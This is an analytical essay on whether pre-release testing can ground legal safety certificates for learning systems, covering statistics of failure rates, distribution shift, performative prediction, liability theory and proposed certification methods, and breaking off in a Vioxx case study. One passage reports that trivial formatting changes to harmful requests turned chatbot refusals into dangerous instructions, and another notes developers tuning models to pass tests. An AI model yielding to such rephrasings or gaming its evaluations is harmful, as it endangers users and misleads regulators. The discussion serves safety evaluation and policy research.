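# Can testing before release support legal certification of learning systems?

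## What a safety certificate claims and what a test can show

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Examples include spam filters, programs that read X-rays, driverless cars and chatbots. Some don't change after release, some are updated every few weeks or months, and a few keep learning while people use them. Governments want to know whether such systems are safe before the public uses them, and they are turning to ex ante approval, an old method in which the law forbids sale until an authority has reviewed the evidence and accepted the product. Many products, from medicines to artificial heart valves, already need this approval.

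Ex ante approval rests on the assumption that a product will behave in use roughly as it behaved in the test. This is nearly always true of a steel bolt, but less reliably true of a learning system, whose error rate depends on the cases it handles, the people who operate it, and sometimes the effects of its own release on the world around it. Whether a test run before release (a pre-deployment evaluation) can support a legal certificate for such a system depends on what the certificate promises and on some fairly simple statistics.

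### Four legal forms

Medicines are a familiar case of ex ante approval. With rare exceptions, a company may not market a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, and the company must first show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use. The manufacturer runs the laboratory, animal and human tests, and FDA staff evaluate them.

American cars go on sale without any such approval. Under the self-certification process described in the *New Manufacturers Handbook* (2025) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the manufacturer certifies that a car meets every applicable federal safety standard, and must use "reasonable care" in doing so. NHTSA enforces the rules afterwards. It has run compliance tests since 1968, and a manufacturer that fails to tell owners or the agency about a defect risks civil penalties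 of up to $27,168 per violation.

The CE mark on a toy in a European shop refers to a conformity assessment, the EU procedure for showing that a product meets its legal requirements. The maker first analyses the toy's hazards, from chemicals to flammability. According to the testing company Eurofins, the maker can then either verify the toy against harmonised European standards or send it to a "notified body", an outside organisation that examines the design. Either way, the maker keeps a technical file. Portail Qualité's *Toy Safety in the EU*, a Luxembourg government brochure, lists the toy's components and materials, the safety assessments and the test reports among the file's contents. When the maker does all the checking alone, the procedure resembles American self-certification.

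The fourth form is outcome-based monitoring, in which an authority judges a product by what happens in real use and can restrict or withdraw it. The FDA regulates vitamin pills and other dietary supplements this way. It does not approve them, and companies can sell many of them without notifying it. The agency inspects factories, monitors reports of adverse events, and intervenes when a supplement or ingredient raises a public health concern.

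Most products are subject to some mixture of these. European toys carry the CE mark and also fall under Safety Gate, the alert system through which national authorities warn each other about dangerous goods. Alerts rose 13% in 2025 to 4,671, the highest level on record, according to the European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026). Toys made up 16% of them, or roughly 750, Mazzantini (2026) reported for the news site Eunews. Nobody has divided that count by the number of toys on the market, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Some of the rise may also come from better searching, as Mazzantini credits digital surveillance and the help of more than 1,200 online marketplaces. Still, even objects as simple as toys plainly need monitoring as well as conformity assessment.

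### The certificate as a conditional claim

A certificate, in the broad legal sense, is a formal statement that a named product meets a stated requirement under stated conditions. Written out in full, a safety certificate would claim that version v of the product, used in conditions C by users U, causes harm at a rate below p, and that the evidence supports this with a stated confidence, such as 95%.

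A hypothetical program that reads chest X-rays might have a certificate guaranteeing that version 4.1 misses fewer than 2% of collapsed lungs when trained radiologists use it on adults in hospitals with a certain type of scanner. The certificate would not cover version 4.2, children, or a night shift on which a junior doctor reads the output alone. The conditions and users together make up the operating domain, and the certificate applies only within it.

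Real approvals fill in some of these blanks but usually leave out the number p. An FDA drug approval covers the intended use, and a manufacturer may use an approved food additive only within its "approved uses, specifications, and restrictions". When the FDA approves a drug, it records a judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks for that use. That judgement is worth recording, but it gives later observers no rate to check against.

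Susanne Kuch and Raoul Kirmes work at Germany's national accreditation body, which vets the organisations that issue certificates. In *AI Certification*, they argue that the existing international procedures for certifying products are good enough for AI in general. But they also report that there is no agreed measure of bias in a dataset, no agreed threshold above which a model counts as robust, and no standard test for either. These gaps rather weaken their argument. Because nobody can read off the inner workings of a deep neural network directly, they would have assessors audit the maker's management system and monitor the conditions of use instead. That is a reasonable fallback, but such a certificate concerns the maker's procedures, and a hospital could not learn from it how often the program misses a collapsed lung.

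The conditions C raise a separate difficulty. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, objected that audits before deployment may not fully capture how a system behaves once people use it in particular contexts. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration on holding AI companies to their claims, discusses this objection and accordingly treats proof that a system works as a duty that continues through the system's life.

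### What a clean test proves

Suppose the test conditions match the conditions of use exactly, and the system passes every trial. How safe is it?

Let p be the true failure rate and n the number of independent trials. The system gets through one trial with probability 1 − p and through all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. Now ask how high p could be before a clean run would become surprising, taking "surprising" to mean a chance of 5% or less. Set

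(1 − p)^n = 0.05

and take logarithms, which gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n clean trials, and statisticians know it as the rule of three.

As keyhole surgery boomed, some surgeons reported series of operations with no deaths or no complications at all. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995), published in the *British Medical Journal*, reminded them that a complication absent from a finite series can still happen. For any series longer than about 30 operations, it gave the maximum risk as 3/n, where n is the number of operations.

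A thousand clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, which would mean up to 3,000 failures a day in a system that people use a million times a day. To lower that limit to one failure a day, testers would need three million trials without a failure. The same arithmetic produces the huge mileages cited in debates about driverless cars. A system with a true failure rate of 0.1%, which means a thousand failures a day at that volume, will still get through a thousand-trial test without a failure about 37% of the time.

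The 95% limit is also easy to misuse in the other direction, because it is a ceiling and the true failure rate may lie far below it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who plug the limit into later decisions to be conservative can end up with worse decisions, and recommends using everything one already knows about the risk. When the data contain no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the assumptions, even for someone who starts from ignorance. Two standard statistical ways of representing ignorance, applied to the same thousand failure-free trials, give best guesses of about 0.1% and 0.05%.

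The trials must also be independent. Testers might put a thousand questions to a chatbot that are really a hundred questions, each in ten wordings. If the chatbot always gets all ten wordings right or all ten wrong, the testers have run only a hundred independent trials, and their limit is 3%.

### When the cases change

We have assumed so far that test cases come from the same source as the cases the system handles in use. Engineers call a difference between the two a distribution shift, and it can weaken the evidence from testing more than a shortage of trials does.

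Go back to the X-ray program. Say it fails on 1% of easy images, taken on a good scanner with the patient standing, and on 10% of hard ones, taken at the bedside on a portable machine. The test set is 90% easy and 10% hard:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

That is under the certificate's 2%. An emergency hospital buys the program, and half its images come from the bedside:

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%

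The failure rate has nearly tripled without any change to the software. The margin was already thin, because the rate passes 2% once hard images exceed about 11% of the total.

A changed mix of inputs like this is the easiest kind of shift to handle. If testers report the rates for easy and hard images separately, each hospital can calculate the overall rate for its own mix. But the testers have to know in advance which images are hard, and they need enough of them. A test of 1,000 images on the 90/10 mix contains only 100 hard ones, and even a perfect score on those would not rule out a 3% failure rate on hard images in clinical use. Theorists can also bound how much the error may grow, under assumptions about how much the new cases differ from the old.

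Reweighting fails when the link between input and outcome changes. Suppose a new virus leaves the same shadows on the lung that used to mean bacterial pneumonia. The images look the same and arrive in the same proportions, but the correct diagnosis has changed. The old test set still contains the old diagnoses, so running the program on it again will produce the same reassuring score. Only new cases with checked outcomes can reveal the problem.

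Deployment itself can also cause the change. In the standard example, from *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020), a bank estimates that an applicant is likely to default and so charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper calls such predictions performative because they influence what they predict. A forecast can also make itself wrong. If a traffic service predicts a clear road, drivers switch to it and fill it up, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in a survey of the field.

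Some notation makes clear why this matters for testing. Write θ for a model and D(θ) for the population of cases and outcomes that results once people act on that model's predictions. What the public cares about is the model's average error on D(θ), its performative risk. Before release, though, testers have only data from a world in which something else was making the decisions, perhaps an older model φ. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split the performative risk into two parts:

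PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

A pre-deployment evaluation measures the part before the bracket. The bracket contains the change caused by release, and a larger test set of the same kind does not help estimate it. They write that, in general, existing data provide no information about how a different model will perform after deployment.

Perdomo and colleagues give a toy model that one can fill in with numbers. Let a group of applicants with weak credit records default with probability 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.2θ, where the last term is the effect of the model's own prediction, and let the model predict 0.5 + θ. Before the bank uses any model, θ is 0 and 70% of the group default. A model trained on those records predicts 70%, and a test on held-back records finds it exactly right. The bank deploys it and charges more, and defaults go to 74%. The bank retrains; the model now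 predicts 74%, and defaults rise to 74.8%. The process settles at 75%, where prediction and outcome agree and further retraining changes nothing. An inspector who arrived at that point would find a perfectly calibrated model. The inspector would have no way of seeing, from those records alone, that five in every hundred of these borrowers default because of it. (Applicants with good records get the mirror image, and their defaults fall from 30% to 25%.)

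Retraining does not always settle on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the measure of error is mathematically well behaved and the population reacts mildly enough to changes in the model, and they show that it can fail to settle if any of these assumptions does not hold. A more basic problem for a certificate tied to version v is that every round of retraining produces a new version.

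The categories overlap a little. In the loan example, deployment changes the relationship between an applicant's features and repayment, as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) describes. Borrowers may also alter their profiles to get a better prediction, an effect that *Learning the Distribution Map in Reverse Causal Performative Prediction* (2024) separates from the change in default rates. Performative shift is distinct because its cause does not exist until the model is released.

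*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) claims that performative effects occur whenever a prediction concerns people. That may be right, but the effects may be small. If the 0.2 in front of θ were 0.002, the bank's 70% would hardly change and the old test would still work. Somebody therefore has to measure the strength of the feedback for each use, mostly after release. The records also need careful interpretation, because a correct warning can look like a false alarm in a hospital's data if doctors act on it and prevent the illness.

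### Why the law acts before harm at all

Because a test leaves so much uncertain, legislators might let firms sell untested systems and make them pay for any harm. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) argues that the choice between lawsuits and safety rules depends on four conditions: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether victims would actually sue, and what each system costs to run.

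Firms' knowledge of their own products is usually a reason to prefer lawsuits to regulation. A firm tends to know its product better than an agency does, and if it expects to pay for accidents, it will choose its precautions accordingly. A regulator who cannot tell firms apart has to hold them all to one standard. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), showed that the best single standard suits a firm of average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little.

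Regulation often has an advantage over liability because firms may be unable to pay for the harm they cause or may never be sued. In Shavell's model, a firm under liability alone compares the cost of taking care with its expected payment, p(x) × q × min(h, y), where p(x) is the chance of an accident given care x, q is the chance that a victim sues, h is the harm and y is the firm's assets. A firm that could do $200 million of harm, owns $20 million and expects a suit half the time will plan as though the harm were $10 million. Suits are unlikely when harm spreads thinly over many people, takes years to appear, or is hard to trace to its source. For such reasons, Shavell concluded that activities with serious hazards to health or the environment should face direct constraints.

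Lawsuits cost nothing until something goes wrong, while regulation burdens careful and careless firms alike. But lawsuits are expensive once they start. *Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives.

The legal scholar Roee Sarel (2023), in *Restraining ChatGPT*, applied the four conditions to ChatGPT and found that three tend to favour liability: AI developers know more than regulators, rich developers can pay, and regulation across borders is expensive. The fourth, the likelihood of suit, favoured regulation, partly because learning systems change. By the time a victim gets to court, the system may have learned the right answer, and the evidence of what the old version did may be gone. The result depends on the paper's running example, a lawyer who puts a chatbot's mistake into a brief, where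 the harm is modest and falls on one client. Sarel accepts that harm to the wider public could grow quickly and that the ability to pay would then be in doubt. With a small developer and a large harm, the four conditions together could easily favour regulation.

Later writers have argued both sides. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) collects arguments for acting early, including that AI harms, like harms to privacy and public health, can stay latent for a long time. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that systems which adapt and depend on context will produce harms that no advance procedure can reliably anticipate, and that lawyers have neglected remedies after harm occurs. Critics of licensing whom NTIA quotes worry that requiring approval before release would protect large companies from new competitors.

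Shavell usually favored using both a minimum standard and liability. Suppose firms sometimes escape suit or cannot pay in full, but not too often. A minimum standard then requires more care from firms that liability alone would leave careless, while the threat of suits leads riskier firms to do more than the standard requires. The standard can therefore be lower than it would have to be without liability.

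This analysis has two limits when applied to certificates. First, Shavell's "regulation" means any requirement "imposed before, or at least independently of, the actual occurrence of harm". This includes the American car standards that no agency checks before sale, so an argument for regulation does not by itself justify requiring approval in advance. Second, the model assumes that either the firm knows how much harm it could do or the regulator knows some part of it that the firm does not. When a hospital starts using a learning system in a setting where nobody has tried it, the developer and the regulator may both be ignorant of the failure rate.

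## The argument that learning systems cannot be certified, and a proposal to certify them

Some researchers think nobody can remove this ignorance before release. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that no test available today can show in advance that a system built with deep learning (the training of large neural networks) is safe, and that laws that assume otherwise will lead to unsafe products being certified. Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University's law faculty, one of the paper's four authors, then co-wrote *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026), which proposes a way to certify such systems. The two papers differ mainly over what a certifier has to know before generalising from a test.

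### The argument from missing theory

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A regulator tests a sample of a product's behaviour and infers how the product will behave in cases nobody tested.
2. That inference is sound only with a causal theory, meaning an account of which variables affect the result and how.
3. Nobody has such a theory for deep learning.
4. So a good score on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule, cannot certify that a system is safe.

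Crash tests illustrate the second premise. A car that protects its occupants at 100 km/h should also protect them at any lower speed, because engineers know how speed and the car's construction affect the outcome. One test therefore covers a range of untested crashes.

Stanovsky and colleagues describe a toy safety benchmark that a chatbot can pass by reacting to a single word, "help". A model that recognises dangerous requests gets the same score as one that only reacts to the word, but the two behave differently once a user rephrases a request. Researchers call such tricks shortcuts and often find that large models have used them.

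The paper also tests 11 real models on requests from AIR-Bench, a collection of 5,694 dangerous requests, such as one for bomb-making instructions, that a safe model should refuse. The researchers took 160 test cases and generated 20 versions of each, with the same meaning but different formatting. Another model graded the 35,200 answers. Changing a few characters, for example from lower to upper case, sometimes turned a refusal into instructions. For most models the safety score varied by at least 5 percentage points between formats, or eight of the 160 cases, and for Mixtral 8x7B it varied by as much as 20 points.

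Levy and Perl cite this as a result about "leading" models, but the 11 models tested were openly available, had roughly 7 to 70 billion parameters, and were well behind the best of their time. The result also counts slightly against their argument, because a test run in advance found the weakness. A certifier could test randomly chosen formats and report the average or worst score. The experiment is strong evidence against benchmarks with one fixed wording, but much weaker evidence against testing in general.

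Stanovsky and colleagues propose replacing benchmarks with two tiers of rules based on how a system is used. For uses where a malfunction would be too grave, such as medical devices or border control, the law would forbid autonomous AI, however well it scored, and require a human to oversee and answer for every decision. Auditors would examine the system's real outputs. For uses where society can tolerate malfunctions, such as games and spam filters, the law would require warning labels like those on cigarettes and leave the choice to users. Regulators would assign uses to tiers and would not need to keep up with each new model.

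The rule is simple, and it still applies when a new model is released. But a doctor working with a program is also a system with an unknown failure rate. Levy and Perl cite research showing that people who supervise fast automated systems tend to accept whatever the system suggests. Stanovsky and colleagues recognise this danger and call for research on interfaces that keep the human from becoming a "rubber stamp". Finding out whether such an interface works would mean testing it on a sample of cases and generalising from the results, without a causal theory of either the model or the doctor.

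### Whether a certifier needs a theory

Medicine has long done without the second premise. Lithium is a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, yet its mechanism remains unknown after seven decades of intensive research, according to *At 75 Years, Is Lithium the Gold Standard in Bipolar Disorder?* Doctors still have good evidence that it works. A drug monograph distributed by Skyscape cites a Cochrane review of nine studies with 825 patients, in which lithium prevented relapse better than a placebo. The ethicist Alex John London has used lithium and aspirin to argue that opacity alone is no reason to keep AI out of medicine. *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, which argues against using opaque systems, calls this the best objection to its case.

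In these trials, random assignment takes the place of a theory of how the drug works. If chance alone decides who gets the drug, any difference between the groups that is larger than chance would produce must come from the drug. Random sampling works similarly for failure rates. The 3/n limit holds for any system, provided the testers draw their cases at random from the population the system will face.

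Stanovsky and colleagues reply that developers modify their models until they pass, so the models end up fitted to the test. They report that this happens even with hidden benchmarks. The problem is real. A developer who submits twenty unsafe versions, each with an independent 5% chance of passing, has a 64% chance of getting at least one certified. A certifier can deal with this by counting the attempts and by drawing fresh cases after the developer has frozen the model.

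The harder problem is that a trial only shows what happened to the people enrolled in it, and extending the result to others takes further assumptions. For drugs, these assumptions are often tolerable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* presents both London's argument and a rebuttal. The rebuttal is that researchers often claim that the effects found in drug trials carry over to ordinary practice, whereas a learned model may do much worse in another hospital in the same city. Trials of learning systems are still worth running, but each one supports conclusions about a narrower range of patients and settings than a drug trial does.

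A causal theory would help with this problem, though less than the crash-test comparison suggests. American airbags killed people in low-speed crashes that they should easily have survived, even though the reasoning behind that comparison implies that slower crashes are safer. In 1996 NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 1,664 lives, while it was investigating crashes in which they had killed children. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2008) lists 284 confirmed deaths as of January 2008, including 180 children. Carmakers redesigned the bags to inflate less forcefully, and NHTSA found that airbag-caused deaths of child passengers in low-speed crashes fell by 83%.

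Stanovsky and colleagues could reasonably cite this case in support of their argument. They write that when cars or drugs do harm, engineers and scientists revise the causal theory and regulators revise the rules, but that deep learning has no theory to revise. In this case, though, the theory did not prevent the deaths, and investigators exposed the gap by counting them after sale. *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* raises a related doubt about medicine, where knowing a mechanism may not be enough to predict whether a trial's result will hold for other patients.

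The third premise is nearly right, but very small networks are an exception. Engineers can prove how such a network will behave on every input in a region, including untested ones. They use a logic solver, which either finds an input that violates the required behavior or proves that none exists. Levy and Perl describe how researchers did this for a version of ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks have about 300 neurons. The computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, and the method stops being practical at a few thousand neurons, so the premise still holds for anything like a chatbot.

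### How much error a new population can add

Suppose a certificate covers only a stated operating domain. The real cases will still differ somewhat from the test cases, and a certifier would like to know how much error the difference can add. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit for programs that give yes-or-no answers:

error in use ≤ error on the tests + ½d + λ

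Both new terms depend on a family of models, for instance all the networks that training a given design could produce. Any two models in the family disagree on some fraction of the test cases and some fraction of the cases in use. The term d is twice the largest difference between those two fractions for any pair. The term λ is the smallest sum of test error and error in use that any single model in the family could reach.

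The proof uses h*, the model with the smallest total error. In use, our model can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree in use at most ½d more often than they do on the tests, and on the tests they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Our model's error in use is therefore at most its test error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the tests and in use.

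The limit can be very loose. In the X-ray example, hard images made up 10% of the test set and 50% of the images in the emergency hospital. If the family contains two models that disagree on exactly the hard images, their disagreement rate rises from 10% to 50%, so ½d is 40 percentage points. The limit on error in use is then 1.9% + 40% + λ, or at least 41.9%, while the actual error was 5.5%.

How much of this can a certifier measure before release?

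The test error is easy to measure. To estimate d, the certifier needs cases from the place of use but not the correct answers to them, so a hospital could hand over a batch of undiagnosed X-rays. In practice, the certifier can estimate this kind of distance by training a second program to tell the hospital's images from the test images. If it can't, the two sets are close. But to provide a guarantee, the theorem adds a correction for sampling error that grows with the complexity of the family. With a million images from each side and a complexity score (the "VC dimension") of 1,000, which is tiny for a neural network, the correction alone is about 68 percentage points. Images collected before the release also can't represent cases that will arise only because of it.

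λ is out of reach, because it depends on the correct answers for cases in use. A certifier who had those answers for a fair sample could simply measure the error there and would not need the theorem. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the relevant case, and without it the rest of the bound promises little. With the new virus from the last section, which changes the diagnosis but not the images, d is zero and all the damage is in λ, since no single model can give both the old diagnosis and the new one for the same shadow. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) makes the same point in general terms: closing the distance between two populations may not be enough.

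### A certificate with a number in it

Levy and Perl agree that benchmarks cannot certify learning systems. They propose instead that a public authority first set a tolerated failure probability, δ, and a domain, ε. The domain is the range of variation, such as glare on a camera or different phrasings of a question, within which the system must behave steadily. The developer then computes an upper limit on the system's failure rate within ε and gets the certificate only if that limit is no higher than δ.

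The first stage, setting δ, is a political decision. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, by which society accepts some deaths in return for mobility, and to the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Setting δ publicly would give approval an explicit numerical threshold, which most approvals lack. Anyone with access to the system could also try to refute the certificate by sampling the system again against the same δ and ε. The developer would have to repeat the sampling after a significant update.

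For the second stage they rely on two existing tools. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, set out the first, for networks that sort images into categories:

1. Take an image and make, say, 1,000 copies with small random changes, none larger than a set limit.
2. Run the copies through the network. For each, record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal, bell-shaped curve. If they don't, rescale them with a standard formula (the Box-Cox transformation) and check again. If they still don't, stop without a result.
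4. Read off from the fitted curve what share of all possible copies would push the network past a danger threshold, such as 60% confidence in a wrong label.

In the paper's worked example, 10,000 copies of one image, each with small random changes, gave an average score of 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and 95.91% of a normal curve lies below that point, so about 4% of such changes would produce a confident mistake. One could measure a failure rate that high by counting the mistakes. The curve is meant for estimating the rate of failures so rare that a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none.

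RoMA applies to one image at a time. The second tool, gRoMA, repeats the procedure over a sample of images from one category, averages the results, and gives a margin of error. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) tests the tool on a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories, using 100 images per category. The score estimates how often a small random change leaves the network's confidence in the label almost the same. It ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes, all of which were Airbus A320s. The paper states a margin of error of 5 percentage points, with a less than 0.16% chance of a larger error in each category.

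In effect, this gives up the second premise of *Beyond Benchmarks*. Both tools treat the network as a black box and use no causal theory of it. Their results therefore depend entirely on the sampling and the fitted curve, both of which have serious weaknesses.

The gRoMA score counts only images that the network classified correctly to begin with. The network in the experiment had an accuracy of 93.7%, so the score leaves out its mistakes on about 6% of ordinary test images. A high score means that the network's correct answers are stable, but the network could still be wrong often.

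The margin of error is also weaker than it looks. gRoMA calculates it using Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that a sample average differs from the true average by more than a given amount, when every value lies between known bounds. A robustness score is a probability, so the only certain bounds are 0 and 1. With those bounds, 100 images and a margin of 5 points, the inequality allows a chance of up to 61% that the average overstates the truth by more than the margin. The paper's much smaller probabilities depend on the assumption that all scores lie within five standard deviations of the average.

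The method also relies on scores being normally distributed. Before rescaling, this was true of fewer than 13% of the 10,000 images that Levy and Katz examined. After rescaling, the procedure finished on 82% of the queries in one experiment and 90% in another. Passing a check for normality is still weak evidence about extreme cases. On a normal curve, a one-in-a-billion failure lies about six standard deviations from the mean, while the most extreme of 1,000 samples typically lies a little over three. The method has no samples beyond that point, so it assumes that the curve stays normal.

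In *Towards Robust LLMs*, Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared RoMA with exact counting on six networks small enough for the exact method to finish. The two methods agreed well, to within about one percentage point. But the true failure rates in those networks ranged from about 11% to 95%, and agreement to within a point at such rates is no evidence that RoMA is accurate at rates near one in a billion. On the ACAS Xu networks, the exact method timed out after 24 hours, so RoMA could not be checked against it.

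### The emergency-braking case

Levy and Perl apply their scheme to a camera system that brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. They set δ to the aviation figure of one failure per billion hours of operation and divide it among three problems: glare, a scratched lens, and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. They weight each problem by how often the car meets it, and the weighted failure rates must total no more than δ.

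With made-up weights, say there is glare for 5% of driving time and a scratched lens for 1%, while sensor noise is always present. The authority could then allow 4 failures per billion hours of glare, 30 per billion hours with a scratched lens, and 0.5 per billion from noise:

0.05 × 4 + 0.01 × 30 + 1 × 0.5 = 1 per billion hours

This sensibly turns a vague goal into separate targets, and a developer who misses one knows what to retrain for. The developer would next sample images in which the network correctly detects a pedestrian, add simulated glare, scratches and noise, and apply gRoMA. The calculation would therefore exclude any pedestrian the network misses in the original images.

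The case study is a plan, and Levy and Perl leave the certification of a real deployed system to future work. Certifying one would probably be difficult. They note that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance the sample size needed for a δ of one in a billion and 99% confidence. If scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the developer would need about 2 × 10^18 images, which would take more than 70,000 years to test at a million images a second. The units also differ, because δ is a rate per hour and gRoMA estimates a probability per disturbed image. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 108,000 images an hour, so if every frame were a separate chance to fail, the tolerance per frame would be about one in 10^14.

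If δ were relaxed to one in a thousand, a developer would need about 2.3 million images by the same calculation, which is manageable.

Levy and Perl acknowledge several other limits. The method covers random disturbances but not deliberate attacks, which matters a good deal for chatbots, whose users often try to get round the safeguards. Sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness. The certificate is void outside ε, so they would add a monitor that detects when conditions have left the domain and brings the vehicle to a safe state. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes a certificate based on a similar idea, which would record the tested region and a prescribed action for when the system leaves it.

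Levy and Perl's answer to non-normal scores is less convincing. When the 2025 study simulated typing errors in sentences given to a small language model, the scores failed the normality check even after rescaling. The estimates were still within 0.2 points of the exact figures, but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer holds. They suggest redefining ε until the scores pass the check, for example by swapping words for near-synonyms instead of introducing typing errors. That would restore the guarantee, but it would not cover the typing errors that the public would still make.

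### Whether future use will follow the stated distribution

Even a flawless calculation would depend on ε and the weights describing what happens on the road. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) make this point most strongly for chatbots in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*. They argue that one can always write down a probability distribution over possible conversations, but that doing so gives no reason to expect future conversations to follow it. What users type next depends on their own choices, the interface and the chatbot's last reply. The certifier has to say which population the test cases represent and why it is the right one for the intended use.

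They cite an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios. Participants with help from a language model identified the relevant conditions less accurately than participants using their usual resources, although the models did well when tested alone. Some users left out important information, and others did not follow good advice. A test on complete, well-phrased questions could have given a precise failure rate, but that rate would not have applied to these users' conversations.

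The objection does not rule out every certificate. Mukundan and colleagues accept that a bounded workflow may permit a defensible distribution. Their example is a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, which is a favourable case because the disease has a clinical definition and visible signs. Good test results support using the program to detect the disease in such photographs, but using it to decide on referrals in a particular clinic would take further evidence from that clinic.

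They propose a "validity case" in place of a pass mark. This is a reasoned account of the evidence for each claim an institution relies on. The institution has to state exactly what it claims, show that its data measure it, address competing explanations, and justify applying the evidence to the particular people and setting. It also has to specify who answers complaints, who can suspend the system, and which changes require a new assessment. The developer supplies evidence about the system's capabilities, and the organisation using the system must justify its local use. An independent assessor should check the case where the stakes are high or the assumptions are contested.

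The proposal's worked example is an employer who wants to reject applicants automatically, using a model that predicts who will stay for a year. The model did well on past employees, and managers read a low score as a sign of poor diligence. The assessor would separate three claims. The forecast has some support, but only for people hired through the old recruitment process. The inference about diligence has no support, since people also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers. The employer must therefore withdraw it. Nobody has shown that rejecting low scorers improves recruitment, so automatic rejection has to wait for evidence. If evidence later supported a narrower use, the assessor could permit that use alone, with monitoring. If evidence contradicted a material assumption, the employer would have to suspend the affected use and reconsider past decisions.

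This can identify errors that no failure rate would reveal, because even if the model forecast retention perfectly, the managers would still be wrong about diligence. It also requires a great deal of judgement. Mukundan and colleagues reject any universal accuracy threshold, and they say further study is needed on whether different assessors would reach consistent conclusions. A developer refused under Levy and Perl's scheme could at least rerun the calculation. A regulator could ask for both a validity case to defend the domain and a statistical limit within it. The maker of the braking camera would then have to show that glare takes up 5% of driving time before anyone used that figure in the calculation.

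## Drug approval and the painkiller Vioxx

American drug regulators already ask for something close to both. They want trials with a statistical test fixed in advance, and they approve a drug only for the patients, doses and purposes that the evidence covers. Drugs are easier to certify than learning systems in one important way, because the molecule sold is the same as the one tested. The record of drug approval therefore gives a fair idea of how well advance testing works when conditions are good.

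### Trials and the label

A company tests a new drug on animals first and then, if the FDA doesn't object, on people. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 healthy volunteers, according to Emory Hope Clinic's *About Clinical Trials*, and is meant to identify the most frequent side effects. Phase 2 gives hundreds of patients the drug for a first indication of whether it works. Phase 3 lasts one to four years and has 300 to 3,000 participants, according to the FDA, and provides most of the safety data. Researchers usually assign participants at random to receive either the drug or a placebo or older treatment.

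The law requires "substantial evidence" that a drug will have the effect its maker claims under the conditions of use in its label. For approval, the FDA must also judge that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, according to the agency's draft guidance for drug companies, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026).

The label is a long document for doctors that lists the drug's approved uses, doses and warnings. It works as the drug's operating domain, but it binds only the company, which generally may not promote the drug for anything else. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for whatever they think it will help. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*, estimated that 21% of the use of 160 common drugs was off-label, and so not covered by the approval, and that about three-quarters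 of this off-label use had little or no scientific support.

### What 3,000 patients can miss

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 of every 10,000 people who take it, and that 3,000 people take it before approval. The chance that even one of them has the reaction is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)^3000 ≈ 26%

If half of the 3,000 are on a placebo, the chance of seeing a case falls to 14%. One case may not be enough, because doctors can easily attribute a single liver failure to bad luck or another medicine. Even if all 3,000 take the drug, the chance of seeing two or more cases is under 4%. Once a million people take it, about 100 of them will have the reaction. By the rule of three, the company would need to give the drug to about 30,000 people beforehand to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

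Trials can also miss common harms. Many older people have heart attacks whether or not they take a given drug, so investigators cannot tell from a single patient whether the drug caused the attack. They can detect an increase only by comparing groups that are large enough, and followed for long enough, for the difference to be distinguishable from chance.

### Vioxx, from 1999 to 2004

Painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen can cause bleeding stomach ulcers because they block two related enzymes, one involved in pain and inflammation and another that helps protect the stomach lining. The drug company Merck developed rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, to block mainly the enzyme involved in pain and inflammation. The FDA approved it in May 1999 for osteoarthritis, short-term pain and menstrual pain. By then, about 5,000 people had taken it in trials, which showed no clear excess of heart attacks.

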